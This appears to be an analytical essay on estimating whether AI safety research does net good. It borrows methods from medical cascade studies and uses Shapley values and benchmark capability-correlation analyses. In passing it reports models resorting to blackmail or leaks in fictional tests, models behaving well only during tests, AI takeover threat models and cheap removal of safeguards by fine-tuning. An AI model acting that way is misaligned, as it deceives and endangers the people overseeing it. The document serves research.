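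Among 1,022 people whom researchers told about an abnormality on their MRI scan, biopsies that found no tumour rose from 97 to 169, and biopsies that found cancer rose from 18 to 40. Among the 2,046 people who were not told of any abnormality, biopsies that found no tumour rose only from 127 to 138. The MRI findings therefore probably led to many of the extra biopsies, but the researchers did not check whether people had biopsies of the same organ in which the scan had shown an abnormality.

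The number of cascades also depends on how hard people look for problems. *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging* (Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of checking scans from the first 1,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British imaging study. In one, radiologists (doctors trained to interpret scans) read every scan. In the other, the radiographers who operated the scanners flagged anything worrying they happened to notice, and a radiologist then checked it.

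When radiologists read every scan, they reported potentially serious findings in 179 people, 21 of whom proved to have a serious condition. The radiographers' flags led to reports for 18 people, 5 of whom had a serious condition. The lighter check therefore spared about 145 people a false alarm but missed 16 serious conditions. False alarms also led to invasive procedures for 12 people without a serious diagnosis. UK Biobank preferred the lighter check. Whether it was right depends on how much the 16 people would have gained from an earlier diagnosis, which the study did not measure.

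Many cascades stop early. *A Just Standard* (Graham, Hallowell and Savulescu, 2021) cites a study in which 63% of the research volunteers advised to see a doctor did so, and 38% of those had further tests. About 24% of those advised therefore had further tests (0.63 × 0.38 ≈ 0.24). A chain with several uncertain steps is much less likely to reach its end than to pass any single step.

### Prescribing cascades

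A prescribing cascade occurs when a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes a second drug to treat it. Amlodipine, a common drug for high blood pressure, can make the ankles swell. A doctor who doesn't recognize the cause may prescribe a diuretic, which makes the body pass more water. Changing the first drug might have been better, because the diuretic can cause problems such as dizziness and falls.

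Researchers look for these cascades with prescription sequence symmetry analysis, which Jesper Hallas introduced in 1996. They take everyone who started two drugs, A and B, within a set period, such as a year, and count how many started them in each order. If A doesn't affect the use of B, about as many people should start B after A as before it. Everyone in the count took both drugs, so lasting differences between people, such as sex or a chronic illness, have little effect on the result.

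Suppose that 450 people started amlodipine and a diuretic within a year of each other. If 300 started amlodipine first and 150 started the diuretic first, the crude ratio is:

crude ratio = 300 ÷ 150 = 2.0

This ratio could be misleading if diuretics were becoming more popular, because people would then tend to start them later for that reason alone. To correct for the trend, researchers look at the whole population around the dates on which people started amlodipine. Suppose that, on average, 12,000 people started a diuretic in the year after such a date and 10,000 in the year before:

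ratio expected from the trend = 12,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1.2

adjusted ratio = 2.0 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67

The trend alone would lead to 180 people starting amlodipine first (150 × 1.2), so the other 120 are possible prescribing cascades. With numbers this small, the adjusted ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.0. That whole range is above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess.

Even so, the order might have another cause. Diuretics also lower blood pressure, and some doctors may have added one because amlodipine alone did not lower it enough. Other patients may have developed heart failure, which also makes the ankles swell, after they started amlodipine. The method can therefore identify pairs of drugs worth investigating, but doctors still have to examine individual cases to find out why patients received the second drug.

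### A procedure for tracing research

Each of these studies required decisions about what starts a cascade, how long to follow it, whom to compare, which events to count and where to stop. Tracing the capability papers, products and investment that may follow a safety paper requires the same decisions. The time limits this table gives for research are only suggestions.

| Choice | ECG before cataract surgery | Safety paper |
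|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An ECG done only to prepare for surgery | The paper's first public release |
| Window | 90 days | Two years for papers, five for products and investment |
| Comparison group | Patients who had the surgery without heart tests beforehand | Similar research topics without such a paper |
| Events that count | Heart care that an abnormal ECG could plausibly lead to | Capability papers that use the method, products that include it and investment that depends on those products |
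| Where to stop | Day 90 | The first event that would have happened anyway, or the end of the window |

The investigator should choose the trigger before looking at what followed. Studying only safety papers that became famous for their commercial uses would overstate how often safety papers have such uses. A better sample would include every safety paper from one conference, or a random selection of them. The investigator should also take care with the release date, because a company may use its own researchers' method for months before they publish it.

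A longer window catches more of the real effects but also more unrelated events. In the cataract study, the extra tests and visits peaked within two weeks of the ECG. Research spreads more slowly, and products and investment take longer still, so a single short window would miss them.

The stopping rule also has to prevent double counting. If a paper improves a product and the product's revenue pays for a larger training run, these three events form one path to faster progress. The investigator can list all three but should count only how much earlier a given level of capability arrives as a result.

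### From a safety paper to investment

Suppose an investigator matches each of 20 safety papers with a research topic that was equally active at the time but had no such paper. Over the next two years, the topics with a safety paper average 60 capability papers and the comparison topics average 45, so the estimated effect is 15 extra papers per topic. If 30 of the 60 papers cite the safety paper, counting citations instead would give an estimate of 30, twice as large. These numbers are invented, but the cataract study shows how much this kind of counting can overstate an effect.

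A citation is weak evidence of influence because researchers may cite a paper to give background, compare results, acknowledge a rival or disagree. They can also use an idea without citing it, especially in a company that keeps its methods secret. The investigator therefore needs the text and code of the later papers to see whether the new system uses the method. If it does, researchers can train the system with and without the method and measure the difference. This shows how much the method contributed, but not whether the capability researchers would have found it themselves.

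To link a capability paper to a product, an investigator needs technical documentation, dated experiment records and interviews with the product's developers. The company's records might show that its engineers tried the method only after reading the paper, or that they already had something similar. User tests could show whether the method made people more willing to buy the product. Outsiders rarely have access to such evidence, and the company has a stake in the conclusion.

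To link a product to investment, the investigator needs budgets and investors' proposals from before and after the launch. A company that raises money a month after launching a product may have started negotiating long before the launch. Even if the product persuaded the investors, they might otherwise have put the same money into a rival AI company. The investigator therefore has to estimate how much investment in AI would not have happened at that time without the product.

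The order of events is also misleading because safety researchers often study problems that appear in new, stronger models, and the progress that produced those models tends to continue. Capability gains would then follow safety papers even if the papers had no effect, just as patients with unrecorded heart trouble may have both more ECGs and more visits to heart specialists. The claims that RLHF led to chat products and that interpretability findings changed model design need evidence beyond the order of events.

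Sequence symmetry analysis could help when many laboratories adopt the same two methods. Suppose that, within a year, 30 laboratories used a safety method before a capability method and 10 used them in the opposite order. The crude ratio is 3. But if the number of laboratories adopting the capability method doubles every year, that trend alone would produce a ratio of 2, so the adjusted ratio is only 1.5. With only 40 laboratories, the uncertainty range is about 0.7 to 3.1, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The analysis also can't be applied to a one-off event, such as the launch of the first popular chatbot, because it requires many cases to count.

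Comparison groups also become harder to find further along the chain. There are many research papers to compare, but few major products and even fewer waves of investment. The investigator has to rely on judgement for the later steps, as the doctors did when they reviewed hospital records in New York. It is best to estimate each step separately, so that others can see which estimate they disagree with.

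For example, an investigator might see a 50% chance that a capability paper would not have appeared without the safety paper. If so, there might be a 40% chance that a product depended on the capability paper and, if it did, a 30% chance that an investment depended on the product. The chance that the whole chain holds is then 6% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3). If the investment brought stronger AI 60 days closer, the expected acceleration through this chain is 3.6 days. If each of the three chances could be half or twice as large, the expected acceleration could be from about half a day to 29 days.

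## Drawing up the account: baseline, credit and entries

An estimate such as 3.6 days of acceleration becomes useful only when someone weighs it against the other effects of the same work. As with strokes and brain bleeds, that requires a common unit. The unit here is hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Adding up the hazard month by month gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is then:

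probability = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard is 0.1% a month for ten years, H is 0.12 (0.001 × 120) and the probability of a catastrophe is 11.3%. H is more convenient than probability because hazards from different dangers can be added together. Two independent dangers that each have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe have a combined chance of 84%, not 120%. For small risks, H and the probability are nearly equal.

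The account of a safety technique is a sum:

change in H = −(hazard removed if nobody changes behaviour) + direct harm + (value of a month × months of acceleration) + behavioural response

A negative total means the technique lowers risk. The hazard removed is how much the technique would reduce hazard if developers and users carried on as before. Direct harm is damage the technique itself does. Acceleration is how much earlier a given level of capability arrives because of the work. The value of a month is the cumulative hazard added when progress arrives one month earlier. It is used to convert acceleration into hazard, and researchers disagree widely about its size. Behavioural response is the hazard people add by using a safer system more boldly or trusting it too much. It can be negative if the work makes people more careful.

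Technical gain, commercial value, information, and talent and funding all enter the account as months of acceleration. False reassurance enters as behavioural response.

Here is an account with invented numbers, in units of one ten-thousandth of H:

| Entry | Estimate | Change in H |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard removed | 100 units | −100 |
| Direct harm | 5 units | +5 |
| Acceleration | 2 months at 20 units a month | +40 |
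| Behavioural response | 15 units | +15 |
| Total | | −40 |

If H starts at 0.12, the technique lowers it to 0.116, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 11.31% to 10.95%. The benefit would disappear if the acceleration were four months instead of two, or if each month of acceleration counted for 40 units instead of 20.

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* similarly argues, without the arithmetic, that people should ask how much acceleration RLHF brings relative to the alignment it provides. In the example, the technique removes 80 units after direct harm and behavioural response, or 40 for each month of acceleration. That is worthwhile only because a month is worth less than 40 units. The ratio therefore can't show whether a technique is worthwhile without a value for the month, and, like the therapeutic index, it doesn't show how large the net benefit is.

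### Entering each effect once

Estimates for different entries often overlap. Suppose an investigator compares accident rates before and after developers adopted a technique. The second rate already includes the effect of any bolder use, so in the example the investigator would find a benefit of 85 units, not 100. Subtracting another 15 for behavioural response would count the same effect twice. To measure the full 100, the investigator would need a test that holds people's behaviour fixed.

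Early release can also appear in two places. If safety training lets a company release a model three months early, the harm people do with that model in those three months is a behavioural response. If the sales help pay for stronger models sooner, the months gained are acceleration. The investigator can enter both because they are separate effects.

The value of a month already includes the safety research lost when people have less time. An investigator who uses this value shouldn't also reduce the hazard removed to account for that lost research.

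### What would have happened anyway

Every entry compares the world in which the work was done to a baseline in which it wasn't. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares research to a game in which each technology makes others easier to unlock. Whether a discovery does net good then depends on its place among other discoveries as well as on the discovery itself. It also depends on who else is close to making the discovery, because most research brings forward a result that others would have reached later.

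Suppose a team publishes a safety method that removes one unit of hazard a month and makes AI progress 1% faster for as long as developers use it. Over ten years, the method removes 120 units and brings progress forward by 1.2 months. If each month of acceleration adds 20 units of hazard, the method also adds 24 units.

Now suppose that another group would have published the same method 12 months later. The method's effects differ between the two histories only in the first year. The team's work therefore removed 12 units and brought progress forward by 0.12 months, which adds 2.4 units. The table shows what happens if someone allows for the other group on only one side of the account:

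| Allowance for the other group | Hazard removed | Hazard added | Change in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 24 | −96 |
| Safety and capability | 12 | 2.4 | −9.6 |
| Capability only | 120 | 2.4 | −117.6 |
| Safety only | 12 | 24 | +12 |

A company could reach the third row by arguing that its rivals would soon have found the capability gain, while claiming ten years of safety benefits for itself. This overstates the net benefit twelvefold. A critic who makes the opposite mistake would report a small benefit as a harm. The symmetry rule guards against both errors by assuming that if the capability gain would have come anyway, so would much of the safety gain.

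The rule includes the word "much" because the two gains might otherwise have come at different times. Rivals might have found the profitable use of a method within three months, while nobody applied it to safety for two years. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, relies on a similar difference in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He imagines that everyone who considers AI very dangerous stays away from AI companies. He expects that progress would slow only slightly, because others would take up the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown but thinks the overall result would be bad, since he believes companies that take the risks seriously can do safety work that others would not.

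That may be right, but it needs evidence about both kinds of work. Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, so it would be better for someone else to estimate the two delays.

Delays are also uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another group would have found the method after 3 months, a 30% chance of 12 months and a 20% chance of 48 months. The most likely delay is 3 months, but the average is 14.7 months, mostly because of the small chance of a long wait. An investigator who enters only the most likely delay would understate both the benefit and the harm by a factor of about five.

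The example also assumes that the method has a steady effect. A method might instead give AI progress a single boost of two months. The field would then be two months ahead until the other group published, and then the two histories would be level again. A dangerous system that arrived five years later would come no sooner, unless the early boost had attracted money for further research. But the safety method would also have been ready for that system either way.

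### Dividing the credit

Many safety results need several contributors, and each can truthfully say that the result depended on them. *Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of two donors, Alice and Bob, who each put $1,000 into a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. If either donor withdrew, there would be no benefit, so each has an individual impact of 15 units. These impacts add up to 30 units, twice what the project produced.

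The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total without this problem. It takes every order in which the contributors could have joined, works out how much each one adds on joining, and averages the results. If Alice joins first, Alice adds nothing and Bob then adds 15. If Bob joins first, Alice adds the 15. Each therefore gets:

(0 + 15) ÷ 2 = 7.5

The shares always add up to the total. Contributors who play equivalent parts get equal shares, and someone who would add nothing in any order gets nothing.

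Individual claims can also add up to less than 100%. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, so neither made a difference to whether the world had it, but the Shapley method gives each half the credit. The same reasoning applies to harm. *Shapley values* describes ten people who all copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, when the first release alone does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, but the Shapley method assigns each a tenth of the damage.

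The shares can be unequal. Suppose a laboratory has one research post and three equally good applicants, and the work is worth 100 units whoever does it. The laboratory adds 100 units if at least one applicant joins before it, which happens in three-quarters of the possible orders of joining. Its share is therefore 75 units, and each applicant's is about 8.3.

The shares depend on how the investigator counts contributors. In another of the source's examples, a government builds vaccination clinics and a charity sends reminders that bring in 500,000 more people. The reminders would be useless without the clinics, so the charity gets credit for half, or 250,000 people. If ten government bodies were all necessary and the investigator counts each separately, the charity gets one-eleventh, or about 45,000, for the same work. Anyone dividing the credit for RLHF should therefore state whether they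 count OpenAI as one contributor or as several teams.

Shapley values are useful for dividing praise, blame or money after the fact, or when a funder wants to add up the accounts of many projects without counting the same benefit twice. They are a poor guide to a single decision. Suppose that Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can complete that project, which produces 15 units, or fund another that produces 10 by itself. Her Shapley value is 7.5 for the first and 10 for the second, so choosing the higher value would lead her to the project that produces less. She should instead decide by the marginal difference, which is how the world would differ between her two choices.

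If neither funder has paid yet, they do better by talking, because each could fund a separate project worth 10, for a total of 20 instead of 15. Coordination matters for harmful results too. If ten laboratories are about to publish a method that would speed up AI, one laboratory changes little by holding back, but all ten together could change a lot, so they should also work out the marginal difference a joint decision would make.

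### When less misalignment means more misuse

A technique can lower one risk from AI and raise another, so the account needs a separate line for each risk. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* is a useful checklist. Besides faster progress and a false sense of security, it includes the concentration of power, political polarisation, a hostile relationship between people and AI systems, and harm to the systems themselves if they turn out to matter morally.

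Alignment techniques create a conflict between preventing misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and preventing misuse, in which people use it to do harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers AI systems that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work. Such a system might take control from humanity if it had the wrong goals. If it reliably did what its operators wanted, they might take control instead. Alignment makes this second danger worse because operators must be able to predict a system's behaviour to carry out a long plan with it.

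They don't think the conflict follows from the meaning of alignment. A system that served everyone's interests would have no victims. A system might also be aligned well enough not to seize power itself, but not well enough to help someone else seize it. But current techniques work for whoever controls the model. Someone who can train it further can use RLHF to give it different aims, and a small amount of extra training can remove its safeguards.

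The best reply, from the same paper, is that even if alignment always increased misuse, it would be worth having when it reduced the risk of an AI takeover by more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest work that might avoid the conflict altogether, such as research on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when people try to manipulate it, and policies that reduce competition between developers.

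The sizes of the two effects depend on beliefs that vary enormously from person to person. In a remark collected in *Quotes*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Those chances correspond to about 10 and 6,931 units of hazard. Suppose two people agree that a technique removes a tenth of that hazard and adds 50 units of misuse. The one who starts from 1 in 2 will find that it removes 643 units overall, while the one who starts from 1 in 1,000 will find that it adds 49, so they may disagree about whether to use it.

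Misuse also includes what governments and companies do with their own models. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that censors can use alignment methods. Developers can remove facts from the training data, train a model to refuse certain questions, or filter its answers as it writes them. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Changes to the hidden instructions of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, apparently moved its answers towards Musk's political views.

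Ball and Hackemann discuss the reply that censors have other means. China already keeps out Western models, so much of the censorship belongs in the baseline. But a ban also deprives a country of a useful product, whereas training lets a government keep the product and remove only the political content. The extra censorship that training makes possible should therefore count against alignment research. Ball and Hackemann don't want the research to stop, because models without safeguards would also do serious harm. They call for outside audits, competition between models and tests that reveal what a model suppresses.

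### Safety that the market wants

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that alignment work may raise the risk of catastrophe even when it succeeds. Customers, governments and the press want AI systems that behave well, so companies have good commercial reasons to pay for alignment. Nielsen calls the result market-supplied safety. It makes AI easier to sell and so hastens artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.

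Nielsen thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the knowledge it would uncover, such as a cheap way to make a deadly virus. Alignment can stop one system from revealing such knowledge, but other people will build systems without those limits. In one experiment Nielsen cites, researchers spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

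In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares aligning an AI system to making matches safe. Societies protect themselves from fire mainly through building materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades, which cost the United States more than $300 billion a year. Markets supply safety well when customers feel a failure at once, as with air travel, but badly when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution. Nielsen therefore advises people to work on what the market neglects, and to ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

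Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that if a single superintelligence will come to dominate the world, its alignment matters most. Nielsen answers that alignment is still only part of making the world safe, and that companies will supply plenty of it.

This answer weakens Nielsen's own charge that each researcher does harm. If companies would hire someone else to do the same alignment work, a researcher who takes the job adds little safety but, by the symmetry rule, also little acceleration. The advice about careers still largely holds, since a person whom the market would replace can usually do more good elsewhere. Nielsen's case also doesn't cover alignment work whose value customers can't see, such as looking for a model that behaves well only during tests.

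Wei Dai, also collected in *Quotes*, similarly distinguishes problems that company leaders can recognise from problems they can't. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see that it has a serious fault. Solving that fault may therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to solve the faults they can't recognise. The argument depends on whether leaders would wait. If they would release the system anyway, solving the visible fault makes it safer without bringing the release forward.

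The AI researcher Andrew Critch holds that no technical result is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An obedient AI system will help its user build a dangerous one if asked. Tools for understanding a model also help developers improve it, and an honest model will answer truthfully even when the person asking has bad aims. Critch therefore wants safety researchers to work out a social model, an explicit account of how people will apply their ideas. He does not assume that acceleration is always bad, because if computing power keeps accumulating, a later breakthrough could lead to a more sudden and dangerous jump in capability.

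Nobody can predict the uses of an idea very far ahead, and Critch admits to having no simple method for it. A researcher could build a social model to justify whatever project they already prefer. But even a short forecast is better than none. Before publishing, a researcher can list who will be able to use the method within a year, what each of them wants, and whether giving it to a smaller group would keep most of the benefit. Refusing to do alignment research doesn't solve the problem, because advanced AI may then arrive without it.

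### How accounts go wrong

The entries leave plenty of room for motivated reasoning. Most of the effects are in the future, so a researcher can lengthen one delay or shrink one probability until the total is what they hoped for. Nielsen points out that alignment researchers are often very well paid for interesting work that their friends admire, which makes it hard for them to conclude that it does harm. Critics can have a stake too if, for example, they have publicly opposed a company for years. As with counts of medical injuries, the investigator should fix the entries, the baseline and the time period first. Someone who would lose from a favourable result should then fill in the same account independently.

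Some accounts include only near-term effects. This favours the technique by leaving out later investment, but it can also leave out benefits. If work on today's models helps people align much stronger ones later, most of the hazard it removes also lies in the future. An investigator who extends the period for acceleration therefore has to extend it for safety too.

False precision is harder to avoid. In the first example, suppose the hazard removed is between 50 and 200 units, the acceleration between half a month and four months, and the value of a month between 10 and 40 units. With the other entries unchanged, the total could be anywhere from −175 to +130. Reporting only the central figure of −40 would suggest that the technique is clearly worthwhile. *Quotes* doubts that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to tell whether a project is good or bad on balance without making an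 arbitrary choice. It also asks whether people have allowed for good and bad effects that nobody has thought of yet.

The range can still be useful, because it shows which estimate to improve. Here the harm from acceleration alone runs from 5 to 160 units, so better evidence about it would help more than another study of direct harm.

### Odds barely above even

When Wiblin asked whether someone could be 60% confident that an AI safety project would do more good than harm, or only 51%, Karnofsky answered that it was "worse than 51/49". He expects the odds to come closer to even as people learn more. A promising alignment method might draw people away from another that would have worked, give false confidence, or help a small group seize power. A good researcher might do net harm by annoying the wrong official. Trying to keep options open has the same problem, because a government may use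 a new power badly.

Wiblin replied that the odds look more like 60/40 for work such as interpretability and security, considering only the next 20 to 50 years, although most projects will probably make no difference either way. Karnofsky agreed that such odds are more reasonable for a smaller aim. He was thinking of people who want to improve the next several billion years, and he would be nearly as unsure about malaria nets by that standard. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* very tentatively estimates a 60% chance that AI safety work as a whole has done net good so far.

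Uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms does not justify doing nothing. If a project has a 49% chance of making things worse, cancelling it has a 51% chance of doing so. The size of the effects matters as well as the odds. A project with a 51% chance of removing 1,000 units of hazard and a 49% chance of adding 1,000 removes 20 on average. A project with a 60% chance of removing 10 units and a 40% chance of adding 10 removes only 2. Karnofsky still works on AI safety because he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify it.

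The larger project's advantage, however, depends on odds that nobody can estimate finely enough. If they are 50.05 to 49.95, the project removes only one unit on average, and the smaller project is better. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer projects that can start small and stop if they go wrong, and versions of a project that keep most of the safety benefit with less acceleration. For instance, a researcher could share a method first with the people who need it to protect existing systems.

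## Measuring how much capability a safety technique adds

Estimating how many months of acceleration a safety technique causes requires knowing how much capability it adds. Most published measurements compare many models, but only a comparison of the same model with and without the technique can show what the technique caused.

### The balance between safety and capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how much a safety method improves a safety score and whether people could use it to raise scores on ordinary capability tests. They illustrate this by comparing two models with a starting model, A. Model B is safer than A and equally capable, which is a clear gain. Model C is both safer and more capable than A. Because extra capability can help or harm, C's better safety score doesn't establish that it is less dangerous than A.

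Part of C's improvement might have come from capability alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice inputs unlike those it learned from. Among ordinary image-recognition models, the more accurate ones also tend to be better at this. Someone who simply builds a more accurate model will therefore get a better safety score, but the model is no safer than its accuracy would lead one to expect. Researchers should claim only the improvement beyond that trend:

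differential safety progress = safety score − safety score expected at that level of capability

Suppose each extra point of capability usually comes with half a point of safety. A technique takes an average model from 60 to 64 on capability and from 70 to 75 on safety. The four extra points of capability would normally come with two points of safety, so the technique's net safety gain is three points rather than five.

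Some researchers object that they must advance capabilities because certain dangers appear only in stronger systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the many people already working on them. This reply partly weakens their own warning. If so many others are advancing capabilities, much of the capability a safety researcher adds would have come soon anyway, and under the symmetry rule that portion should count for little.

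### A risk sheet in practice

Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a risk sheet, a list of questions for researchers to answer in an appendix to their paper. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, includes a completed one. The paper describes a way to find the pattern of activity inside a language model that goes with a concept such as honesty. Researchers can then read the pattern to see whether the model is lying, or strengthen it to make the model more honest. These are some of the answers about capability:

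| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capability? | It mainly improves transparency and control. The underlying model is fixed, so capability doesn't improve in any broad way. |
| How might it hasten general capabilities or catastrophe? | People may worry less about deceptive AI, so developers and countries may race harder. |
| Does the ability in question depend strongly on general intelligence or education? | Box left empty |
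| Does the work advance safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities? | Box left empty |

The experiments in *Representation Engineering* complicate the first answer. On five standard question-answering tests, choosing the answer that the model's internal activity marked as correct gave an average accuracy of 68%, compared with 62% for ordinary prompting with the same number of examples. Training a model to be more honest also raised its accuracy on ordinary questions. *Representation Engineering* takes the first result as a sign that the models already contained information about which answers were correct. If so, the method made existing knowledge easier to use without adding any, which is still a capability gain in the looser sense.

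A sheet's usefulness depends on its answers. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) says that it speeds up AI only in the way any comprehensive model of society might, a claim nobody could check. The sheets are more useful for identifying side effects that a capability test would miss. In a sample sheet for a method of finding trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that reliable detection might lead armies to trust AI more and so to use it in weapons. This effect belongs under behavioural response in the account.

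### Capabilities correlation

*Safetywashing* replaces verbal answers with a statistic, the capabilities correlation, which measures how closely scores on a safety benchmark follow general capability across models. The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

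Next they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This weighted sum, the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. In other words, models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Each model's capability score is its value on this component:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

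Here z is the model's rescaled score on a test and w is that test's weight. Llama-3 70B, one of the strongest models in the set, scored 4.58, and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

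The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and reversed rankings would give −100%.

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. *Safetywashing* treats anything below 40% as low. These are some of its results:

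| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Holds conversations that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
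| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists attacks that add computer-generated text to a prompt | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Safetywashing, the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress, can be unintentional. People tend to label anything from a safety team as safety research, and grant applicants have reason to describe their work that way.

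A negative correlation means that stronger models do worse. In this set, they were more likely to agree with whatever the user believed. The WMDP result is almost true by definition, because the benchmark lowers a model's score for answering biology questions correctly.

Small changes in a metric can decide the result. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The reason is easiest to see for a model that always states the same confidence, c, and is right with frequency p. In a simplified form, its Brier score, where lower is better, is:

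Brier score = (p − c)² + p × (1 − p)

The first term measures calibration. If one model is 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated and the first term is 0. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, because the second term falls as accuracy rises above 50%. The other measure leaves out the second term.

### Newer models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for analysis. They compared rankings between groups of benchmarks instead of calculating a single capability score. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to be more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others in their own group, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was negative. The findings held in separate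 analyses of the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it.

One example is BBQ, a test of bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models.

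Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that use a language model as judge tended to rank models similarly, even if they were meant to test different things. A high capabilities correlation may therefore partly reflect a shared scoring format.

The evidence is less settled for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Success at recognising harmless records had a correlation of 85% with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, among the first nine models, but only 16% among 20 models. In another test, stronger models seemed more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44% between capability and safety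 among 21 models. Among 40 models it was −16%, and the difference could be due to chance.

Such swings are unsurprising with so few models. If the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* were a random sample, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value from about 0 to 69%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because models from the same company resemble one another. The 40% cut-off is therefore only a rough guide, and anyone who uses these figures should recalculate them as new models appear.

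### What the correlation can't show

A correlation between benchmark scores and capability across models doesn't show what a particular technique causes. Suppose a technique adds five points to every model's truthfulness score without changing capability. The models keep the same order, so the correlation stays the same, even though the technique has no capability externality. Something similar happened with TruthfulQA. *Representation Engineering* raised one Llama-2 model's accuracy from 30% to about 70% by reading its internal activity instead of its usual output, without changing the model. A funder who rejected all work on benchmarks that correlate highly with capability would have missed this result.

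A technique can add capability even when the safety benchmark it improves has a near-zero correlation with general capabilities. For example, the technique may involve so much extra training that the model also gets better at mathematics.

*Safetywashing* argues for benchmarks that correlate weakly with general capabilities, partly because agreements to compare safety methods only on the same model tend to break down. In early work on whether image recognition could cope with blurred or damaged pictures, researchers used measures that adjusted for general accuracy, but later papers drifted away from them. This is a good argument about public leaderboards, where anyone can enter a larger model, but it matters less for an account of one technique, because the investigator can choose the comparison.

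A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is useful, as *Safetywashing* acknowledges. Random numbers would have a correlation of about zero. The R-Judge measure that fell to 16% gives a perfect score to a model that calls every record harmless, even though such a model would be useless as a monitor. AgentHarm, which Wang and colleagues also tested, counts an agent as safe if it tries to do harm and fails, so an agent can score well because it is incompetent. Even a well-made benchmark is only a surrogate endpoint, as heart rhythm was in the trial of heart drugs.

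### With and without the technique

As with direct harm, the simplest way to measure a capability externality is to test two copies of a model, one with the technique and one without. If the technique involves training, the copy without it should receive an equal amount of ordinary training. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the technique with the effect of more training. Training results also vary by chance, so the investigator should repeat the training several times.

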